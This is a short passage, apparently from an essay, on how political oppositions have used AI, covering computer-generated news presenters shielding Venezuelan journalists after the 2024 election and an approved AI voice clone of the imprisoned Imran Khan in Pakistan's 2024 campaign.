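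AI has already done some jobs for oppositions. After Venezuela's disputed election of July 2024, journalists who feared arrest had two computer-generated presenters read their news reports, so that no reporter had to appear on screen. This protected people who were already willing to act, which may help an opposition more than inventing supporters would. The experiment in which AI raised the number of people signing a real petition suggests that it can also recruit, at least when joining carries little risk.

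Pakistan is a more ambitious example. While Imran Khan, a former prime minister who had fallen out with the army, was in prison before the February 2024 election, his party used an AI copy of his voice to deliver speeches from notes he had approved. Candidates backed by the party won more seats than any other group, despite heavy restrictions on their campaign. But the army's preferred parties formed a coalition government, and Khan stayed in prison.
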